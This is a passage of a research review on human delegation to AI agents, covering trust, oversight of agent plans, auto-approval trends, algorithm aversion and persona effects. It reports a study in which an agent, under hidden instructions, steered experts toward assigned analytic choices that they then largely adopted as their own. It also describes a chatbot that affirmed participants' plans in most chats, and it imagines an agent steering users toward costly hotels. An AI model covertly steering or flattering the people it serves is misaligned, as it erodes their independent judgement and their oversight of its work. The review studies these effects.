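Several of the four factors were associated with how much automation people wanted. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, as did those who had used AI for that task before and those who expected to save money. People who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it. Privacy worries varied widely between areas but were not associated with the wish to automate once the analysis controlled for the other factors.

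In their written answers, participants often favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work while the person stays involved, supervises it or makes the final decision. A single scale from "do it myself" to "let the agent do it" can't capture this preference. For example, someone may want an agent to prepare an entire tax return but refuse to let it submit the return.

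The survey describes what people say about imagined agents, and they may delegate more boldly in practice. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on research into roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. But these people chose to use Claude, and someone can delegate a consequential task and still check every line of the result.

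### Plans that look right

One way for users to keep control is to have the agent write a plan before it acts. He and colleagues (2025) tested this with 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Users could inspect the plan and step in. According to Dizon and colleagues, the agents succeeded when the plan was good and the user stayed involved while the agent carried it out.

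Pochampally and colleagues write that users easily "mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible but contain subtle errors. "Mistrust" is ambiguous here. Dizon and colleagues take it to mean that trust falls, but the finding makes more sense if people trusted the agent when they shouldn't have, because a plan that looks sound gives them no reason to lose trust until something goes wrong.

A plan could mislead a user by leaving out a step. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for a meeting on Monday morning. The agent proposes to search for flights, choose the cheapest, pay with the company card and add the trip to the calendar. Every step is sensible, so a user who checks the plan for a wrong step won't find one. But the plan doesn't include checking the arrival time, and the cheapest flight may land on Monday afternoon.

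Approving a plan is the part of delegation most like taking advice, because the user can still say no before anything happens. A persona could therefore plausibly affect this step. The experiment by He and colleagues was about user involvement and plan quality, so it doesn't show whether people would read a plan from Maya less carefully than one from a plain panel.

### Regret without a mistake

Users can also be unhappy with an agent that has done the job properly. Pochampally and colleagues watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with this range of actions. Each student gave it five tasks: find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work, and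 check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

Trust fell most when the agent sent the email, to 3.1 on a five-point scale. Users also most wanted the agent to ask before acting on this task, at 4.65. Checking the assignment did not provoke the same reaction, although the researchers considered it the highest-stakes task. They suggest that people become wary when an action is both irreversible and visible to others.

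That may be right, but five tasks are too few to establish it. The researchers also classed the assignment check as irreversible, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could open before submitting anything. The email was the only task in which the agent's action affected another person. Students may have been reacting to that, or to the agent acting rather than only reporting.

Students may have given the agent a lower trust rating for email because a sent email can't be taken back, rather than because they thought it wrote bad ones. As with the Friday payment run, it is sensible to require approval for an irreversible action, even if the agent makes no more mistakes there than elsewhere. Someone who measured only how much control students wanted could mistake this sensible caution for distrust.

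Students also regretted letting the agent act without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The usual measures of reliance don't capture it, because they would count accepting a good email as appropriate reliance even if the user had not meant to send one. Researchers who study delegation need to record what the user authorised as well as whether the output was right.

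A persona could contribute to this kind of regret if it leads people to give vaguer instructions, as the avatars Johanna and Johan seemed to do with some Swiss office workers. An agent told to "sort things out with the professor" has to decide whether to send an email, a decision the user keeps by saying "draft an email and show it to me." If people give Maya vague instructions more often, it will more often do something they didn't expect.

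The students' reaction to email is surprising given the survey, in which communication was one of the areas people were most willing to hand over. But the two groups were very different, and the survey participants only imagined the agent. Perhaps they pictured help with writing, and would have reacted as the students did if the agent had actually sent a message.

### Doing the task or delegating it

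Dizon and colleagues recorded what people did when they could act for themselves or ask an agent. They built a website for managing posts and user accounts, and gave 73 students the same sixteen small tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary pages and buttons. A second group also had a chat assistant and could use either. A third group had both but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

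Students with the assistant clicked, scrolled and changed pages less than those without it, but took about as long to finish. They had to write the request, wait for a reply and check the result, which may have used up the time the assistant saved. Software that counts only clicks would overstate how efficient delegation was.

Students didn't noticeably avoid delegating the riskier jobs, such as deletions. This seems to conflict with the caution over email, but a deletion on a website built for an experiment has no consequences for the student, and nobody outside will notice it. The sample could also have been too small to show a moderate difference between kinds of job.

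The students themselves differed far more, and differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Unless the calculation allowed for it, part of this may reflect the instructions, since half of the students with an assistant were told to use it. Dizon and colleagues conclude that delegation depends more on who the user is than on the task. That claim is too general to rest on sixteen clerical tasks on one website, because the stakes hardly differed between them.

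The size of these personal differences affects how much information a persona test provides. If half of the variation lies between people, sixteen decisions by one person provide much less information than sixteen by sixteen people. The standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.5, or 8.5, so one student's sixteen decisions provide about as much information as two independent ones. A company that gave Maya to 25 employees and the plain panel to another 25 would have 800 decisions, but only as much information as about 94 independent ones would provide. Letting each employee use both versions would remove most of this problem, but employees might then guess what the test was about.

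### An agent with an opinion

Much delegated work involves judgement calls, where an expert could defend more than one choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts let an agent make such choices for them. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, who estimate a programme's effect from data on those who did and didn't take part. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), it set out to examine the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

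Each participant used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data analysis, to evaluate an advice service for farms in an invented cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions and the options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
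| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The whole membership | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article from a German site on AI, adds that the agent was told not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

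On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had had no influence. This means they chose an option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when it favoured the alternative. That difference of 72 percentage points is very large for an experiment on advice.

The result is convincing because the assignment was random, and experts who chose on their own would have agreed with it only half the time. Neither option was wrong, so the researchers couldn't count errors, and the 86 per cent measures the agent's influence but doesn't show whether participants relied on it too much.

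Many participants probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position, and that in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who had already chosen also switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and its disagreement raised the probability of switching by an estimated 53 percentage points.

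#### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Participants may have taken more care over this decision. However, the sides the agent took on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

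The earlier choices matter because they change the estimate. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 per cent before it would extend the service. A choice of measure or method that moves the estimate across that threshold largely determines the recommendation, even if the analyst then weighs the estimate completely independently. The prediction was an exploratory analysis, and with 50 people the gap between 61 and 82 per cent is about ten recommendations, so the exact figure is less certain than the 86 per cent.

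This danger differs from errors accumulating over many steps. The agent could get every step of the farm analysis right and still have determined the outcome. Turner worries that such an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer looking only for mistakes would find nothing to object to.

#### Did the experts notice?

When participants later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A company that relied on such explanations to measure how much its analysts had delegated would badly underestimate it.

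The evidence does not establish the claim in KIberblick's headline that the experts followed the agent without noticing. People asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying where they first heard them. An analyst who weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing could properly repeat it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

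Going along with the agent may have seemed reasonable because it was good at the rest of the job. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The researchers don't appear to have decided at random who worked without the agent, so it may not account for all of the difference. Still, an analyst who sees an agent write correct code quickly may also trust its opinions about which farms to count, even though good code doesn't show that those opinions are sound.

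Everyday agents may influence experts less than the one in this study, which was instructed to take a side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. The task used invented data, and participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. However, ordinary agents also favour certain options. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Many analysts may therefore reach the same conclusion simply because they use the same model.

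#### Position and persona

Herdagdelen and colleagues varied the agent's position but kept its persona the same. All participants used Claude Code, a text-based tool without a face or a voice, so the study can't show whether a friendlier or more humanlike agent would have had more influence. It does show that an agent can determine most of an expert's choices without an elaborate persona. Agreement was already at 86 per cent, so a warmer manner could have raised it by at most 14 percentage points, while a persona that made people stop and think could have lowered it by much more.

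Neither participants' general trust in AI nor their experience or education reliably predicted how much the agent influenced them, according to IT之家. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate link. But if trust mattered little here, a persona that raised trust scores might not have changed these decisions.

### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Agent developers can observe delegation on a larger scale than any experiment. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the public API that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking.

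Users hand over whole tasks more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about the analysis, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

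Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. Watching for trouble instead of approving every action would be a sensible change. But some of the rise in interruptions is to be expected, because users who turn on automatic approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. More interruptions therefore don't prove that experienced users watch more closely, or show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

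Anthropic called the trend a steady accumulation of trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints part of the analysis and includes Anthropic's caveat that some people may always have wanted the agent to act more independently and only gradually changed their settings. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have left long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting even if no individual had changed.

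Overall approval rates are also hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber gives a headline figure of 93 per cent, but a rate that high doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. If 5 of every 100 requests should be refused, a user who refuses 7 may have caught all 5 or none of them. To tell careful users from careless ones, a developer would have to know which requests were bad, or plant some bad ones.

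A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work.

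The 70 per cent figure may overstate how much users decided, because it is easier to tell from a transcript who announced a decision than whose preference it followed. In the farm experiment, for example, an analyst might have typed "measure yield per hectare" after the agent had argued for it.

The study also found that people who knew more about their task delegated more with each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work that experts bring. When the study adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent more in all.

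Longer chains of action are not in themselves a sign of carelessness. An expert can say precisely what they want and what to verify, so they have less need to supervise each step. Verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15 per cent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users of intermediate skill or above. However, the researchers inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected Claude, and they couldn't see whether anyone used the work afterwards.

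Neither analysis compares personas, and both describe mostly technical users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API. Programmers can usually run tests and restore an earlier version of their code. Someone whose agent has paid a supplier or written to a client has neither safeguard, so people in other jobs may not, and perhaps should not, loosen their control at the same rate.

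### What carries over from experiments on advice

The evidence on delegation and the evidence on personas hardly overlap, as a list of what each study changed makes clear.

| Study | What the researchers varied or compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | The imagined task | Stated preferences |
| He and colleagues | The user's part in planning and execution | Trust and performance |
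| Pochampally and colleagues | The task | Ratings and comments |
| Dizon and colleagues | The interface | Clicks, time and use of the assistant |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | The side the agent took | Choices and explanations |
| Anthropic | Users' expertise, as it occurred | Decisions, actions and success |

None of these studies varied the agent's persona. The "AI employee" experiment by Wiles and colleagues came closer, but the managers in it only reviewed finished documents and never gave an agent a task.

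Findings about advice should apply best when a delegating user reads and judges the agent's plan at the start and its report at the end. For example, long explanations made people more confident in an agent's answers, and there is no obvious reason why a long final report would be different. Stated confidence probably matters at least as much as it does for advice, because someone who reads that the agent is "confident all claims are correct" has less to check that statement against than someone with a receipt in front of them.

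The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. In a typical advice experiment, people decide dozens of times whether to accept an answer, and each decision costs them a few pence at most. A user who delegates a task may decide only once, and the result could be a missed meeting or a lost client. Higher stakes might make people ignore a friendly greeting. A persona might make little difference to people who are thinking about the consequences, as the students who wanted to approve every email seem to have been. It could make more difference with the many small, reversible actions that users don't think about individually.

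Experiments on advice also don't test how users write instructions, because the researchers give every participant the same question. A user who delegates has to say what the task is, what the agent may spend and when it should stop and ask. If Maya's manner makes an employee leave out the limit on hotel prices, the mistake happens before there is any answer to accept or reject.

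## When do users rely too little, and does experience correct them?

Users can also reject an agent's work when it is correct. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected most of the correct AI advice that contradicted their first answer. If Maya's cheerfulness made staff a little more willing to accept good work, that might be worth a few extra errors. It depends on why people reject good work and whether they would learn to accept it anyway as they gained experience with the agent.

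### Seeing a model make mistakes

People often become less willing to rely on a machine after seeing it err, even when their own errors are larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They used real applicants' test scores, essay ratings and work experience to predict how well each person had done in the course compared with classmates. A statistical model built on the same information also made predictions.

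Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off those forecasts were. Others saw the model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. The choice covered all ten at once, so it was closer to delegation than to taking advice one answer at a time.

Among people who saw both sets of practice results, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen their own results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put them off using their own forecasts. Choosing their own forecasts cost them money, since the model's would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

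The other studies gave similar results. In two of them, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Injured pride can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than the participant's own.

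Anyone who had expected the model to be nearly perfect was right to lose some confidence in it after an average miss of 23 percentiles, but preferring the forecaster with the worse record was a mistake. This mistake seems to have been less common when the model's advantage was large. The correlation between seeing both records and rejecting the model, calculated from the statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report, was about 0.38 in the first admissions study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. The participants and the payments also differed, so the size of the advantage may not be the only reason.

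*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People may therefore object partly to giving up all control.

### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants gave an estimate before and after seeing advice. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true when the advice was the average of many people's estimates, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

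| Task | Participants | Advice "from people" | Advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' places in the music chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whether one person would find another attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Even in matchmaking, participants gave advice 11 percentage points more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The 119 decision-making researchers who predicted the result had expected, on average, that the human advice would get 14 points more weight. In a further experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose the algorithm over another participant as their adviser for the weight-guessing task.

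The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had seen no practice results chose the model more often than the human. Participants in the 2019 advice experiments never found out how accurate the algorithm was. Together, the results suggest that many people start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see them make errors.

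Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people and found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participants' own estimate than when it was another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

An experienced accounts clerk using an expense agent has all of these reasons to under-rely on it. The clerk can use their own judgement instead, knows the task well, and will eventually catch the agent in a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has none of these reasons. This may be why some companies complain that staff won't use AI while others worry that staff believe everything it produces. One exception is a 1999 study, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people kept agreeing with a computer's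 arguments after seeing it err.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. When advice comes from one random person, it is usually best to move about halfway towards it. The weight guessers should have moved further, because their advice was the average of 415 estimates. It was only one pound from the truth, but they moved less than halfway towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm.

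### After chatbots became common

Most of these experiments took place before people used chatbots every day, and resistance to AI seems to have weakened since. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to the alternative. This difference is small enough that if one person judged an AI and another judged the alternative, the first would be less favourable about 56 per cent of the time. The gap was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Robots provoked more resistance than AI assistants or plain algorithms, so giving an agent a body may make people respond less favourably to it, even if the body makes it seem more human.

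An average preference near zero can hide strong preferences in both directions. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divided about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others didn't change their preference.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people and tries to predict when people will prefer AI and when they will avoid it. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. They tend to accept an AI's sales forecasts but resist its skin cancer diagnoses, even though it can match doctors, because they want a doctor to consider them as individuals. Whether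 a task seems personal can depend on someone's role in it, so a recruiter may see sorting job applications as routine while the applicants see it as very personal.

Tailoring might therefore help in a way the flood-barrier experiment didn't test. An agent that clearly takes account of someone's circumstances might overcome resistance to medical or career advice, though there would be little resistance to overcome in expense checking. The evidence is indirect, because coders rated each study's task for capability and personalization, and tasks that differ in these ways also differ in others, such as how much harm a mistake can do.

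#### Higher ratings, similar donations

People may now trust a chatbot more than a person without behaving differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with another participant, and some had no discussion. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

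Participants rated the chatbot far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing and of higher quality. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, because the £4.60 gap between the chatbot group and the group without advice has a margin of error of nearly £6 either way.

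The ratings partly reflect how weak the human advisers were. They were strangers with no particular knowledge of charities, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 525. People might rate a knowledgeable friend quite differently. Only 64 per cent of those who talked to a person believed they had, but the main results were the same when the analysis included only those who believed it.

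Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the chatbot and the human advisers gave similar advice. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The chatbot itself seems to have favoured giving much more, since it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it to decide. In conversation, however, it adapted to the participant, approving of their plan in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Someone who already intends to give £25 and is told that £25 is generous can trust the adviser completely and still give the same amount.

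The result is therefore weak evidence that trust has no effect on reliance. A proper test would need advisers to recommend something that participants did not already want to do. The experiment also can't show whether anyone relied too little, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

### Forgiveness and betrayal

If people abandon machines for mistakes they would forgive in a person, a humanlike persona might make them more forgiving. De Visser and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the agent was more humanlike, especially when participants were more uncertain. The researchers called this trust resilience.

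A plausible mechanism is that people expect different things of humans and machines. A colleague who makes a mistake may be having a bad day and can learn from it, whereas a calculator that gets one sum wrong is probably broken. If a name and a face lead users to judge an agent as they would a colleague, a single error will seem less serious. Uncertainty should strengthen the effect, because users can more easily excuse bad advice when they can't tell exactly how bad it is.

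Research at the business school INSEAD suggests that giving an AI a name, a gender and a voice could reduce trust as well as increase it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* explains that these cues make an AI seem more capable of thinking, planning and acting for itself, which can make it seem competent and well-meaning. But only something that could have chosen otherwise can betray people, and people dislike betrayal more than an equally harmful accident. The more an AI seems to choose its actions, the worse users expect a failure to feel, so they may decline to rely on it. *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats this "betrayal aversion" as a possible reason people refuse expert advice.

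Forgiveness should matter most after a failure that looks like an honest mistake, such as misreading a blurred receipt. Fear of betrayal should matter most before the user hands anything over, and when the agent could plausibly serve someone else's interests. For example, an AI agent supplied by a travel company might steer users towards expensive hotels, and a charming persona could make that seem more like disloyalty than a poor search result.

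Neither prediction has strong support so far. The INSEAD argument is a theoretical model in which the gain in apparent competence can outweigh the fear of betrayal. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes an attempt to replicate the resilience result. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' accuracy fell in stages from 100 per cent to zero. Trust declined somewhat differently for each agent, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. With only 60 people, the study could have missed a small effect.

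*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 162 studies in which participants dealt with either a person or an artificial agent that performed equally well. Participants saw the agents as less capable of acting intentionally and less responsible for the outcome. Fear of betrayal should therefore have made them more willing to take risks with agents than with people, but they took about the same risks with both. They also considered the agents less competent, which may have offset the weaker fear of betrayal. These results are consistent with the INSEAD model but provide little support for it.

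Resilient trust isn't always good for users. It helps when an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time makes a stray error, because it keeps users from relying on the agent too little afterwards. But in de Visser's experiments the advice was getting worse, so the people whose trust fell fastest may have judged it most accurately. A persona that helps users forgive a stray error will probably also help them overlook a lasting decline in accuracy.

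### Apologies, explanations and the next task

An agent may be able to regain users' trust after an error without having a face. De Visser and colleagues found that the differences between their computer, avatar and human largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair trust as a person would. A company that wants staff to try the expense agent again after an error could therefore have the plain panel acknowledge its errors before commissioning a portrait.

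The effect of such an acknowledgement depends on the reason for the failure. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had participants follow a virtual human or a robot through a simulated military mission. This partner was supposed to warn them of danger but led them into a hazard. It then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Participants who were told of the detection failure regained belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while those told of the deliberate choice regained belief only in its ability.

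There was no difference between the human and robotic partners. In this task, people cared whether the partner had chosen to expose them to danger, as the betrayal argument predicts, but a more humanlike partner did not make the choice seem worse. Agents that act for users will make many choices of this kind, such as booking a tight connection to save money. A user who misses the connecting flight may find it harder to forgive the agent for knowingly taking that risk than for misreading the timetable.

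It is odd that admitting a failure should restore belief in ability, because a partner that has just missed one threat may well miss the next, even if it explains why. Renewed trust after an apology is reasonable only if something has changed, for example if developers have fixed the fault. Otherwise, an agent that keeps making the same mistake may keep trust it doesn't deserve by apologising well each time.

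In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) found that people trusted a customer-service chatbot less after a conversation broke down, but did not carry the lower trust over to the next task. The results also cast doubt on the idea that a more humanlike chatbot earns more trust.

Judging a chatbot separately on each task is sensible if its failures have separate causes. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about refunds may still be able to change an address. But if it misunderstood the question because it handles long messages badly, it will misunderstand other long messages too, and a user who judges each task afresh won't learn to expect this. Users seldom know which kind of failure they have seen.

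### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Most experiments on personas last less than an hour, so they can't show whether the effect wears off. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a four-week experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Each weekday, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Meta's Llama model, about either personal matters or public policy.

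The researchers controlled the model's manner by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity while it wrote. Adding the pattern produced "relationship-seeking" versions, which joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed an interest in becoming closer to the user. Subtracting it produced cool, formal, "relationship-avoiding" versions. The researchers used five settings, from strongly avoiding to strongly seeking.

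| Measure (0 to 100) | Effect of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding versions | Change during the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points on average | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking versions |
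| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |

The friendly versions' early advantage shrank as people came to enjoy them less and the formal ones more, at about the same rate. If both trends continued in a straight line, the remaining gap would close after about twelve more sessions. A one-day trial of Maya would therefore exaggerate how much more staff will enjoy it than a formal version after a month.

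Attachment did not fade in the same way. By the end of the month, participants who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were also more interested in having AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions made this pattern somewhat more common, adding about one case for every 23 people.

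The friendlier versions also raised participants' reliance scores by 2.7 points. The score combined self-reports of wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. The increase was only just statistically significant, and participants did not find the friendlier versions more helpful. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher for reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month even though they found the AI less helpful.

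The researchers didn't track whether the AI was right, so these results don't show that anyone relied on wrong advice. Participants talked with the AI but never delegated work to it. Most of the effects peaked at the moderately relationship-seeking setting, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

The experiment also included versions that could remember earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions without memory still rated them 13 points higher for personalization than people who talked to formal versions rated theirs. A friendly manner can apparently make users think that an agent knows them when it doesn't, and further conversation won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

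### Why experience corrects trust slowly

The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* learned the right answer after every forecast. Most people who work with an agent don't get such clear feedback, so they may never learn how reliable it is.

When errors are rare, users take a long time to learn how often they occur. Suppose an employee believes that the expense agent is 99 per cent reliable, when the true figure is 95. Each month the employee rechecks ten of forty claims and catches 80 per cent of the errors in those ten, which comes to 0.4 errors a month on average. It would take about 90 rechecked claims, or nine months, before the evidence typically favoured 95 per cent over 99 by 20 to 1. Rechecking all forty claims would shorten this to a little over two months. A persona that leads people to check less therefore also delays their discovery that they should check more.

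Chance in the first few claims can lead one employee to trust an agent too little and another to trust the same agent too much. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one error in its first ten claims. Employees who notice an early error may give up on the agent, as many did with the statistical model, and never see the hundreds of claims it would have got right. Those who see ten correct claims keep using it but overestimate its accuracy.

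Users find it harder to learn from an agent's errors when they discover them late. If an auditor finds a bad payment in November, the employee who approved it in March may not remember what the agent reported or how sure it claimed to be. The employee may also blame the supplier, the receipt or a vague instruction. Other errors are never discovered, such as the agent's failure to find a cheaper flight. Growing use of automatic approval among experienced programmers is therefore poor evidence that they have learned how reliable their agent is.

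Even an accurate record can go out of date. A company may replace the model behind Maya but keep the name, portrait and cheerful closing line. Staff who spent a year learning when to trust the old model would see no reason to relearn this, although the new one might make fewer errors or make them on different claims.

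## Which persona choices bring delegation closer to reliability?

A persona helps people judge an agent's work if it leads them to accept more correct output without accepting more incorrect output, or to reject more incorrect output without rejecting more correct output. Otherwise, it may only make them more lenient or more strict.

Few experiments on personas measure how people treat both right and wrong output. The table lists the options with the most directly tested first.

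| Persona choice | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence that tracks accuracy | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, several experiments | Better judgement when the statements are informative |
| A standing reminder to verify | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, 400 people | Better judgement on one of two tasks |
| A warm manner | Acceptance of right and wrong answers, 199 people | More acceptance of wrong answers, and probably of right ones |
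| Reasons or doubts matched to the user's trust | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, 20 or 30 people per group | Fewer mistakes, if users report their trust |
| Questions instead of answers | Accuracy of final answers, 98 people | No gain, and slower decisions |
| A friendly or a scientific manner | Three questions per person, 57 people | Too few people to tell |
| A humanlike expert or a talking machine | Tasks with predefined instructions | No significant difference |
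| A track record for each task | Indirect evidence only | Promising in theory |

### Warm and formal manners

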